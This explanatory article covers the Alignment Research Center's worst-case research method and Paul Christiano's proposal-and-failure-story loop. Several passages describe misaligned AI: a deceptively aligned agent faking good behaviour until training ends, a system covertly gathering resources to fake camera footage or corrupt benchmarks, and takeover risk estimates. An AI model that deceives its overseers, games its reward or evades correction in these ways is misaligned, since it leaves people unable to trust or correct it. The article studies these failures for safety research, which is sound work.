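# The Alignment Research Center's worst-case method and the reasons given for it

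## The Alignment Research Center and the problem it set itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit organization in Berkeley, California, that does mainly theoretical research on how to align AI systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021, after leaving the AI company OpenAI that January. In *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021), he described himself as its only member for the time being. ARC works on intent alignment, which Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) explains as designing AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Many practitioners work on this iteratively, fixing the faults of current systems as they find them. ARC thinks today's leading methods could fail on more intelligent systems, so it looks for methods that are more likely to keep working. If its researchers can see a plausible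 way for a method to fail eventually, ARC considers the method unsatisfactory, even if no experiment has produced the failure.

The organization has stayed small. In early 2022 ARC had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. By June 2023 Hilton had joined them as the theory team's third permanent member, and ARC had up to three temporary researchers at a time. A separate team, ARC Evals, which tested the abilities of AI models, became the independent non-profit METR at the end of 2023. Around the turn of 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers and a few collaborators, including the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. Hilton was then president. Christiano had left by then and returned as executive director later in 2026. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account of two weeks there in late 2025, compares ARC to a university computer science lab, where people spend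 much of the day arguing at a whiteboard about a combinatorics problem.

ARC expects that scaling up modern machine learning far enough would produce severe misalignment. Its reasons start with how training shapes a neural network and what training leaves undetermined.

### What training leaves open

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input into an output, where $\theta$ stands for a very long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The developer collects examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, and chooses a loss $\ell$, a measure of how far the network's output lies from the desired one. A computer then searches for weights that make the average loss small:

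$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The search method is gradient descent. It starts from random weights and computes the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, which gives how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases. It then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning replaces the desired outputs with a numerical reward for what the network does, and adjusts the weights towards higher reward.

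The loss depends only on the network's outputs at the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so two networks that agree there have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Developers guard against the crudest form of this problem by testing the network on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but are not used in training. A good held-out score is evidence about performance on further inputs from that source, but much weaker evidence about performance on inputs from a different source ("out of distribution"). *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, because the training objective uses only data from the training distribution and so cannot specify performance elsewhere.

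The gap matters in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, the same training pipeline could produce models that scored equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently once deployed. Those were failures of accuracy, and a developer who notices one can usually retrain, but ARC worries about the same gap in systems that can plan.

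Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a toy example of what changes when a trained agent has a goal. The agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things, and nothing in training favours the first over the second. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the first agent finds the door, while the second walks competently to a red chair. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general version of the point, a lemma that training an agent in an environment where two goals look alike may produce one that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

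Researchers can also build such cases deliberately in language models. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, which are rules for choosing outputs. Reinforcement learning on a set of training tasks should, heuristically, select the policy with the highest expected reward on those tasks. The policy's behavior on other tasks doesn't affect the selection, but the trained model still inherits it.

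### Outer, inner and deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment concerns the gap between what the programmers want and the loss or reward they wrote. If they want the agent to leave the building but reward it for reaching any door, even a cupboard's, they have an outer alignment problem. Inner alignment concerns the gap between that loss or reward and the objective the trained network pursues. The agent that heads for red things has an inner alignment problem, and would have one even if the reward captured exactly what the programmers want.

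The paper uses "objective" in a narrow sense. A system has one if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on some function represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does not search for anything, so it has no objective in this sense. The paper assumes that a network that searches this way will have a coherent objective, but concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The division into outer and inner therefore fits some possible networks better than others.

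A natural remedy is to make training more varied by adding mazes with blue doors, green doors and red chairs, and this does help. The paper assumes that training reaches an objective more easily the fewer bits it takes to describe. There are $2^k - 1$ descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so an intended objective that takes $k$ bits can have exponentially many simpler alternatives. To rule out each one, training has to include a situation where it and the intended objective call for different actions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this is very difficult for a complicated objective, though not impossible. The count overstates the difficulty, because one situation can rule out many alternatives at once, as a blue door beside a red chair does for most objectives that have to do with redness.

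Variety does not reliably remove one kind of rival, deceptive alignment, also known as scheming. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, which it would pursue once deployed. The paper's example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. The agent is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the first two runs are training. During training, any move towards B leads to a correction that replaces the agent's objective with the intended one. After that, its weights stay fixed. If the agent goes to B during training, it reaches B only once in total, but if it goes to A in both training runs, it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that can work this out does best, by its own objective, to look perfectly trained until training ends.

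Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen:

1. The model's objective extends beyond the present round of training, so that it has something to lose from a correction.
2. The model can represent the fact that training is selecting it for some particular behaviour, and has some idea of what that behaviour is.
3. The model expects the threat of correction to go away at some point.

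In 2019 all three conditions were hypothetical. By 2026 there was evidence bearing on the second. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* cites work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on models that reason about whether they are in training or under evaluation, and about what a likely grader would score highest. Such reasoning does not establish the first condition, because a model could work out how it will be graded just to do well on the current task, without any longer-term plan.

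Christiano wants to rule out a broader category of AI, which he calls egregiously misaligned. Such an AI strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. Deceptive alignment can lead to this. So can a badly chosen reward, because a system rewarded for human approval can sometimes earn more reward by fooling the humans. An assistant that misreads a request or gives mediocre advice is not egregiously misaligned. Christiano's aim is modest in one respect, because he only asks that a model do at least roughly what its makers want.

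### The cost of being safe

A model that does nothing would avoid egregious misalignment, so ARC also requires an aligned training procedure to be competitive with the unaligned benchmark, the ordinary procedure a developer would use if alignment were no concern. A procedure is competitive if it needs only slightly more resources than the benchmark and performs only slightly worse. A proposal fails if it is uncompetitive or if it allows egregious misalignment.

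An alternative can fall short of the benchmark by needing much more computation or by giving up some of the benchmark's abilities, for instance because it forbids the model to use knowledge that no human can check. Christiano has said that it matters a great deal whether an aligned procedure needs 1.01 times as much computation as the benchmark or 101 times as much, and that only measurement could settle the figure. If either shortfall is large, a developer has a strong reason to go back to the benchmark, and competitors who still use it have a strong reason not to switch.

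The comparison also explains why ARC does not propose a safer kind of AI that works on different principles. Its proposals have to keep pace with machine learning as developers practise it, including whatever gradient descent produces.

### Worst case and average case

Computer scientists have two standard ways to judge an algorithm, and sorting illustrates the difference. Quicksort, in its simplest version, compares every other item in a list with the first item, puts the smaller ones to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then repeats the process on each part. If the list is in random order, the two parts are usually of comparable size, so they shrink quickly with each round. Sorting a million items this way takes about 25 million comparisons on average.

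When the same program sorts a list that is already in order, the first item is the smallest, so one part is empty and the other contains everything else. Each later round also removes only one item. The total is $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million items, some twenty thousand times the average.

Average-case analysis gives the first figure and worst-case analysis the second. The average depends on an assumption about which lists turn up, so it is a poor guide if that assumption fails or if someone who knows the program chooses a list to slow it down. The worst-case figure needs no such assumption. Protecting against the worst case can also take little computation. Merge sort, another standard method, needs fewer than 20 million comparisons to sort a million items, whatever order they start in.

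ARC applies the same attitude to a different unknown. With quicksort, the program is fully known and only the list is uncertain, whereas ARC is uncertain about the program itself, because gradient descent produced it and nobody can yet read it. Write $M(P)$ for the set of models that a training procedure $P$ might plausibly produce, given what researchers know. An average-case analysis would estimate the probability that a model from $M(P)$ is egregiously misaligned, which requires knowing which models training tends to favour. ARC asks whether *any* model in $M(P)$ is egregiously misaligned. In the maze example, someone might propose to rely on networks learning "door" more readily than "red thing", perhaps with supporting experiments on small networks. ARC would reject the proposal unless there were grounds to think that no capable network could learn "red thing".

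*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* states the rule in terms of empirical unknowns. When a method's success depends on facts that nobody yet knows, such as how advanced systems generalize, ARC assumes the worst case about them rather than extrapolating from today's systems. Its researchers take turns, with one side proposing a training method and the other describing a case in which it fails.

The analogy with sorting is loose in one respect. The set of all lists of a million items has an exact definition, whereas membership of $M(P)$ depends on the word "plausibly", which takes judgement to apply. A failure doesn't count against a method if it contradicts known facts or requires a model too weak to be of interest, but people can disagree about many of the cases between these and the obviously realistic ones.

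The approach can also rule out methods that would work in practice. In sorting, for example, a programmer who knows that the lists will always arrive in random order can use quicksort without trouble, but a strict worst-case rule would exclude it. ARC acknowledges that its own method may likewise miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. The benefit is that its researchers can go through many ideas quickly.

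### The agenda in outline

- **December 2021:** ARC's first technical report sets out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, that is, of training a model to report what it knows and not what a human would believe.
- **2022:** ARC turns to explanations of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof, and to using them to notice when an output looks good for the wrong reasons.
- **2024:** It begins to estimate how often a model would do something too rare to show up in tests.
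- **2025:** The work comes to centre on whether studying a network's weights can predict its behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs.
- **2026:** ARC opens a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights, and Christiano returns.
- **The long-term plan, as of 2026:** ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

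## 2016–2021: proposing an algorithm, then telling a story of how it fails

Christiano spent years proposing alignment algorithms and finding flaws in them before he wrote down his method for doing this. His main proposal was iterated amplification, in which a person oversees an AI with help from copies of that AI. At a workshop in about 2016, he discussed a hard case for it, in which people who know only one of two languages must oversee translation between them. He thought the people and their assistants might do the learning themselves, and until mid-2017 he found it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without many big changes. By early 2018, he thought it needed additional fundamental ingredients.

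*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique that includes his replies, argues that his answer to one objection tends to worsen another difficulty, and that no single concrete version of the scheme overcomes them all. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which predates his written account of the method, describes him as relatively optimistic about the approach. In June 2020 he published an account of its main obstacle, which he had already written about a year and a half earlier. A month later he proposed a way around it, now known as imitative generalization. In *AMA*, a public question session in spring 2021, Christiano explained that he had left OpenAI largely to work on conceptual and theoretical questions like these.

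That March, in *My research methodology*, he described his procedure of alternately proposing an algorithm and telling a plausible story of how it fails. The post works through three algorithms, each meant to fix the one before.

### Human feedback and the hacked cameras

The first algorithm trains a system on human ratings. The system sees the world through cameras and outputs motor actions. One network, $g$, learns to predict what the cameras would show if the system carried out a plan $a$. People watch the predicted videos and score them, and a second network, $r$, learns to predict the scores. The system then searches for the plan with the highest predicted score:

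$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; r\big(g(a)\big)$$

The score depends only on what the cameras would show. In Christiano's failure story, $g$ models the world better than the people who rate the videos do. Some plans gain influence in ways that $g$ represents but no human viewer could notice, and the system can use that influence to fake what the cameras show. Faked footage can look better than any future the system could really bring about, because controlling what reaches a sensor is easier than controlling the world. So the search picks a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to fake the footage.

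One reader illustrated this with a human-level AI supervised by goblins. The goblins want it to assemble furniture, and they score it by how much finished furniture they see on video. They also lose track of objects that go out of sight. The AI scores well by dragging in furniture from the next office while the cameras are off. It can keep doing this because the goblins replace the missing furniture without understanding why it disappeared.

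Christiano thought that this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew. He suggested checking it further by adding detail, which can expose a story that makes sense only in outline. For example, the system might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or a system designing a computing cluster might corrupt the benchmarks that its developers use to measure the cluster's performance.

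### Iterated amplification and knowledge that assistants cannot divide

Human raters fail in the first story because they miss things the system knows. Iterated amplification tries to keep the overseer ahead. A person $H$ starts out more capable than the AI and trains it directly. Once the AI has some ability, the person takes several copies of the current version, $A_n$, as assistants, and this team oversees the training of the next version:

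$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Train}\big(H \text{ assisted by copies of } A_n\big)$$

For example, an assistant might point out that a plan has a consequence the person overlooked. The hope is that the team always stays ahead of the AI it is training, and that each version inherits the alignment of the last. Christiano meant his failure story to cover a family of such methods, including debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.

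The story starts with an AI that learns to predict a large collection of videos. Gradient descent searches many possible models of physics and selects one that works well, perhaps a complicated mixture of low-level laws and high-level abstractions. This model also predicts events that no camera records, such as what code a computer is running, and those predictions are valuable.

To check the model, the person and the assistants would need to know why gradient descent arrived at it. That depends on many intermediate results, such as summaries of what each half of the data showed. In the story, the AI can't store all of these in its weights, and working them out again takes far more computation than the AI uses when it runs. The assistants therefore have the model but not the reasons for it, and they can't redo the search by dividing it among themselves.

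Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, calls information inaccessible if developers can neither check it themselves nor expect a model to report it correctly after training on things they can check. For example, developers can check what Alice will say next by waiting, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible. Christiano compares such knowledge to intuition. Someone may sense that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, with no argument except a good record of such hunches.

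Developers in this position can refuse to rely on the physics model, but then they lose to competitors who do rely on it. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. It would use up whatever it couldn't measure, including its code quality and its customers' goodwill. If the developers do rely on the model, they face the problem of the hacked cameras again, except that the hacking now happens on computers they can't see.

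In the comments on his methodology post, Christiano granted that it wasn't obvious that amplification couldn't work, and that he didn't think anyone had written up a very clean argument against it. But his rule didn't require one. He had a case that amplification had no apparent way to handle, so he looked for another algorithm.

### Imitative generalization and the world made of atoms

Ordinary gradient descent selects models that predict well, whether or not anyone can follow them. Imitative generalization would search only among descriptions of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with the help of aligned assistants. In a simple version, the search looks for the description $z$ that maximizes

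$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

The first term measures how plausible the person finds $z$. The second measures how well the person can predict the data given $z$. For example, the person might predict the next frame of a video, $y_i$, from the frames before it, $x_i$. Because the person makes the predictions, $z$ has to contain the knowledge those predictions depend on. If an AI made the predictions and explained them, its explanations would not have to match its reasoning. The hope is that a person who can predict the video from $z$ can also use $z$ to work out whether a plan involves hacking the camera.

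The proposal left a lot open, including how to write the descriptions, how to search through them and how to get the person's judgement of plausibility. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an explanation by Beth Barnes based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, also notes how much detail remained to be worked out. Christiano treated the proposal as a family of algorithms and looked for a story in which the obvious versions would fail.

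He imagined an AI that models the world as atoms and predicts human behaviour by simulating them. The computer that holds the training data also consists of atoms, and the AI finds an easy way to read the data off the simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a person or a camera. Suppose $z$ contains the low-level facts needed for prediction, and $h$ contains the further facts that connect atoms to things people care about. Adding a claim to a description can't make it more probable, so $P_H(z, h) \le P_H(z)$, and in this story $h$ doesn't improve the predictions. The search therefore gains nothing by including $h$, and usually does better without it.

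Christiano then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in detail the physics of a situation that includes the computer itself. He called this a temporary relief, since a modified story avoids the contradiction. In that story, the AI has to model some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simpler and quite alien to people. Translating them into human terms would still not improve its predictions. Christiano therefore thought the failure could probably happen, and he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

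Another reader asked why the humans wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict the high-level things they cared about, and have the AI search again. Noticing this might well stop them from acting on a bad plan. But a second search with the same objective would be no more likely to find $h$, and developers who refused to use the result would be giving up a competitive model. To avoid this failure, they would have to change the search objective, which is the kind of revision the method is meant to prompt.

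### The full loop

Christiano keeps a stock of algorithms and failure stories, and what he does next depends on which side is stuck.

- If he has no failure story for some class of algorithms, he looks for one that defeats the whole class.
- If he can't find one, he fills in the details of an algorithm, which makes failures easier to spot.
- If a fully precise algorithm still survives, he wants people to implement it and see how it works in practice.
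- If every algorithm looks doomed, he studies the failure stories and tries to design a new algorithm that handles them.
- If no new algorithm comes to mind, he makes the stories more concrete and looks for contradictions in them.
- If the stories hold up and he is still out of ideas, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* observes that this gives the outline of a research loop but little detail about how to carry out the steps. A commenter on Christiano's post recognized the outline from automatic program design, where it goes by the name of counterexample-guided search. The aim there is to establish a statement of the form

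$$\exists x \;\forall y \;\; P(x, y)$$

Here $x$ would be an alignment proposal, $y$ a plausible world, and $P(x,y)$ the claim that the proposal is safe in that world. The search starts with some $x$ and an empty list $Y$. It looks for a $y$ that makes $P(x,y)$ false, adds it to $Y$, and then looks for a new $x$ that works for every $y$ on the list. This avoids having to consider all possible $x$ and $y$ at once.

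A computer running this search on a well-defined problem can sometimes show that no bad $y$ remains, but people who run out of failure stories have shown much less. Another commenter objected that ruling out every plausible story would seem to require understanding how the algorithm behaves. Christiano replied that this difficulty was a long way off, since researchers could still easily find failures in every algorithm they had. Once they couldn't, they would start trying to explain why no failure story was possible, and that explanation might be a strong argument for safety.

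The method can succeed in two ways. The first is to find an algorithm for which no one can find a plausible failure. Christiano expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find such a failure, rather than on a proof. He expected the practical work that followed to be far larger than the theoretical work.

The second is a general story about why alignment is impossible, which he hoped would show what makes the problem hard or what further assumptions any solution would need. There is some precedent for pursuing both at once. One commenter quoted Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, who switched between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find a way to do it whenever she and her colleagues got stuck. She warned against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task might turn out to be possible.

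A commenter named Ofer sketched a failure story for any competitive scheme that relies on helper models. Suppose that no model is both capable enough to help make other models safe and weak enough for people to trust without further help. Then the scheme eventually has to train a helper that nobody can check. Ofer compared this with evolution, which went from the first mammals to humans, perhaps without producing any creature that met both conditions. The story assumes that no suitable helper exists, and this assumption is the part that most needs an argument.

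Christiano also allows himself to add an assumption about the world if he thinks it makes alignment possible, and to discard any failure story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people have a matching strategy that serves their own long-term interests without leaving them at a disadvantage in the meantime.

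One commenter thought the field was too reluctant to add assumptions and asked whether a different kind would be acceptable. The commenter had designed an agent with safety interlocks and wanted to assume a very low risk that the agent would disable them while its predictive model wrongly predicted that its actions would leave its hardware untouched. Experiments could support this assumption, but it concerns what a trained model is likely to learn. If researchers could freely assume that unlikely errors won't happen, they would be doing average-case analysis again.

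### What counts as plausible

The method depends on when a failure story is good enough to reject an algorithm. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the method, noted that people had raised the translation example against iterated amplification years before Christiano moved on to a different algorithm, and asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", so a story needs little support to count against an algorithm, and amplification had probably never been safe by that standard. He had been most optimistic while writing one of his early posts on the idea, and by the time he finished it he basically had a story about how amplification could fail. In 2016 and 2017 he did not yet have a clear idea of what safety in the worst case required.

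With a bar this low, it may seem that no algorithm could pass. Shah, who also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised this in a second exchange with a story that seems to fit any algorithm:

1. The designers fail to consider some circumstance $C$.
2. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in $C$.
3. $C$ then happens.

Christiano said that this was basically where he starts. He then asks what the rule is, and why it would make the model do something terrible in $C$ when it behaved well in training. He tries to defeat the story by finding another model that does better in training or is easier to learn. If the details contradict each other, he backtracks. He accepts the story if it survives a limited number of these challenges, because nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time. Shah thought that the method takes a good deal of discretion,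 and that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions. He meant this more as a remark about his own abilities than as a criticism.

Another commenter tried to place the standard on a scale of five levels, according to what it takes for developers to be satisfied with a scheme:

1. Naive alignment: they can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
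3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first level and the more careful ones at the second, and put Christiano at the third. He would be closer to the fourth level under a loose idea of plausibility and closer to the second under a strict one. Christiano didn't see much difference between the third and fourth. He thought the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible as work goes on, until it is obviously not a concern, so nobody needs to draw an exact line. He saw the fifth level as a more distant stopping point for the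 same method, and expected experiments to increasingly replace theory on the way there.

His reply makes sense for a research program that keeps improving its algorithms. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular story should rule out a particular algorithm, a decision that depends mostly on the low bar.

The low bar also allows stories about models that simulate every atom or make deductions from a neat list of axioms. Real networks don't work this way, and many people told Christiano that such models were too unrealistic to learn from. He answered that powerful models would probably do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, even if they were messy overall. He also knew of no alignment technique that works *because* a model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a given good property, such as a neuron whose behaviour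 is easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. If a technique worked for simple models but failed for complicated ones, he would work on the complicated ones next.

### The comparison with cryptography

Theoretical computer scientists study hard cases such as lists that slow down a sorting program, or a graph made of two dense clusters joined by only two edges. An algorithm that examines a small random sample of the graph's edges will probably miss both joining edges and treat the clusters as separate. A theorist can usually see this without writing out the whole graph, but could write it out if anyone disputed the claim.

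Christiano admitted that nobody can specify a story about the real world that completely, and that theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He considered this mostly a difference of degree. Some of his stories can be very precise where it matters. For example, if a model learns to make deductions, he can specify the formal language it uses and the order in which it searches for proofs, then show why it becomes misaligned in a toy setting.

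Christiano found a closer precedent in the early years of modern cryptography. By his account, cryptographers began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions such as semantic security. That definition requires, roughly, that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an attacker with limited computing power work out anything about its contents beyond its length. Researchers studying interactive proofs also had intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they had formal ones. But most of theoretical computer science gets through this informal stage quickly. Christiano attributed this partly to the field's preference for problems that are easy to formalize, and added that very few people had yet tried his approach to alignment.

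Wei Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He asked why it didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, and linked to an article about security failures in practical systems. If proofs about well-defined protocols can miss real attacks, informal arguments about neural networks look even less reliable.

Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe a possible attack on a practical system before anyone carries it out, and that the problem is mostly that people don't prioritize security enough. He thought someone with his general training in theory could take almost any system with a security proof and quickly find attacks that the proof didn't rule out. He suggested SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test case. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its security proof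 or, if not, that an interested amateur could find one with moderate effort.

If he is right, the history supports a method built around looking for failures, because people who looked for them usually found them. But he was relying on his general impression of the field and a quick look at one paper on SSH. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases where careful analysis had failed in subtle and surprising ways. He also doubted how far the comparison holds, since cryptographers defend against existing attackers, whereas alignment is more about not creating an adversary.

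Dai also asked whether Christiano would want something like a security proof before trusting an algorithm that had survived the search. Christiano said he would want proofs of whatever key properties could be proved, along with a good deal of testing. He said developers should try inputs chosen to cause trouble. They should also make the training procedure as bad as they can without breaking the assumptions behind the safety argument, and test the resulting models.

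## 2021–2023: why demand a solution that works in the worst case

Christiano's method rejects algorithms that might have worked, so it needs justification, and he and ARC gave several reasons for it between 2021 and 2023. They thought it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment whatever neural networks learn, and they feared that methods that work on human-level systems would fail soon after systems passed that level. They also thought that looking for failures on paper was a fast way to make progress, and that even an unsuccessful search would teach them something. Some of these arguments could hold even if others are wrong.

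In *My research methodology*, Christiano also guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible failure story. That December, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem of training a model to report what it knows (ELK). Their views on the odds differed, but Christiano would have given perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. All these odds concern what theorists might find, not how likely AI is to go well.

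### Expecting the worst and preparing for it

Christiano demanded worst-case solutions without predicting that the worst would happen. In a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that is much more pessimistic about alignment, he explained that he thought exotic alignment technology might remove 25–50% of the total alignment risk. More of his optimism came from thinking that "winging it" would probably work for long enough that early AI systems would have changed the situation completely.

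His risk estimates were correspondingly moderate. In his earlier conversation with AI Impacts, he put the risk from a narrowly defined alignment problem at about 10%. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failures of alignment make the future 10–20% worse in expectation. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that powerful AI systems have "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The following year he published a more detailed set of numbers, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* turns these numbers into diagrams.

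| Outcome | Estimate | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from additional extinction risk, 15% from other mistakes such as a permanent dystopia |

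These estimates are easy to misread. Fortune (2023) quoted Christiano as saying on the Bankless podcast that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI. That is close to the 46% in the table, more than half of which covers outcomes other than AI takeover. Christiano said that only the 15% figure was related to his day job. He also suggested treating all the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

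The 15% already accounts for efforts to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked what would happen without them, Christiano put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50%, though he doubted the question was fully coherent. He wasn't persuaded that takeover was very likely by default, and he had just as little sympathy for people who were confident the problem would be easy.

So he could expect things to go reasonably well and still want a solution that doesn't depend on luck. Christiano and colleagues wrote that with a worst-case solution to ELK, "we no longer have to rely on hope". They thought such a solution would help most if AI progress were fast or people failed to coordinate their response.

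Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another alignment non-profit, argued in 2021 that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often mix them up. Mary Phuong suggested to him that when to *believe* things will go badly and when to *focus* on cases where they do are two separate questions.

One reason to demand a solution that works in the worst case is that something is optimizing against you. Suppose a misaligned AI chooses among a thousand plans, and human reviewers would wrongly approve just one of the harmful ones. The AI will look for that plan, so the safety of the other 999 makes little difference. Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't select models for being harmful. If one in a thousand of the models it might produce is treacherous, and each is equally likely, the risk of getting a treacherous model from one training run is 0.1%. Shlegeris concluded that the risk depends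 on how common such models are, not on whether any exist.

ARC does ask whether they exist at all. If its standard were a forecast, it would be the mistake Shlegeris describes. But he also gave a reason for assuming the worst that doesn't involve a forecast. Cryptographers design systems on the assumption that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does. A system that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. If they can't design one, they learn that they need some other way to keep people from reading the messages. This reason fits ARC's method best. Shlegeris noted that it holds only as long as the pessimistic assumptions don't make the problem impossible.

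He gave another reason that depends on how likely one thinks disaster is. Suppose the probability of success $p$ is a logistic function of alignment progress $a$ minus the difficulty of the problem $d$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{da} = p(1-p)$$

A little more progress helps most when $p$ is 50%, where the derivative is 0.25. When $p$ is 1% or 99%, the derivative is about 0.01, so the same progress does about 25 times less good. Someone who thinks disaster is less than 50% likely should therefore give extra attention to situations that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is more than 50% likely should give extra attention to better ones. On Christiano's numbers, this favours working on harder cases than he expects to meet. One reader pointed out that the calculation also depends on which cases other people are working on, since work on neglected cases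 may do more good.

Shlegeris also mentioned failures that are individually unlikely but very numerous, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. If there were a hundred independent failures of this kind, each with a 0.5% chance, at least one would happen about 39% of the time. This is a good reason to work through a long list of unlikely problems, but it doesn't explain why a single unlikely story should be enough to reject an algorithm.

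### Whether misalignment is a strange failure

Christiano's most basic argument is that an AI that strategically deceives its makers is so far from what they want that they should be able to avoid building one, whatever turns out to be true of neural networks. His methodology post originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky found this description bizarre because he thought they both agreed that such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything, such as paperclips.

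Yudkowsky worried that readers new to the subject, such as someone at the AI company DeepMind, might conclude that a large model trained to please human raters would be safe unless somebody added special code to make it dangerous. He compared misalignment to the buffer overflow, a common security bug in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. He thought misalignment was worse, because nobody could yet show in concrete detail what code that avoids it would look like. In his view, Christiano talked as though the technology for doing things right already existed, and this led people to underestimate how hard Christiano himself thought the problem was.

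Christiano stood by what he had said but replaced the phrase because two people had found it misleading. As an analogy, he described someone worrying that unzipping a malicious file will make their computer log every keystroke and send the log to a remote server. In some sense this is the default for unsecured software, but it is still a strange and extreme thing for an unzipping program to do, and well-written code should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about how compression works. He also argued, against Yudkowsky, that even if optimizing for almost anything produces misalignment, it doesn't follow that people's actual attempts to build useful AI will produce it by default.

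Another commenter made a similar point about bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would collapse at once, but you could reliably make money betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. You can't infer what engineers will build from the proportion of bad designs. The reply was that engineers know how to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody could do the same for AI. Someone else said that bridges may have collapsed quite often during the thousands of years before engineers had exact models. The analogy therefore explains why a mature technology can be safe by default, but it gives little reassurance about an immature one.

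Christiano didn't base his own argument on bridges. He said that if someone asked him whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, his gut response would be "why would that be possible?" One commenter suggested that bridges differ from AI because any bridge will collapse under a heavy enough load, while there may be some way to handle AI well besides not building it.

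The same commenter objected that calling a failure preventable is trivial, since pulling the pin on a grenade and then sitting on it is preventable too. Christiano replied that the claim would be trivial only if prevention just meant not running AI. His intuition that the failure is preventable didn't seem to depend on facts about how networks learn, so he found it plausible that the existence of a solution doesn't depend on them either.

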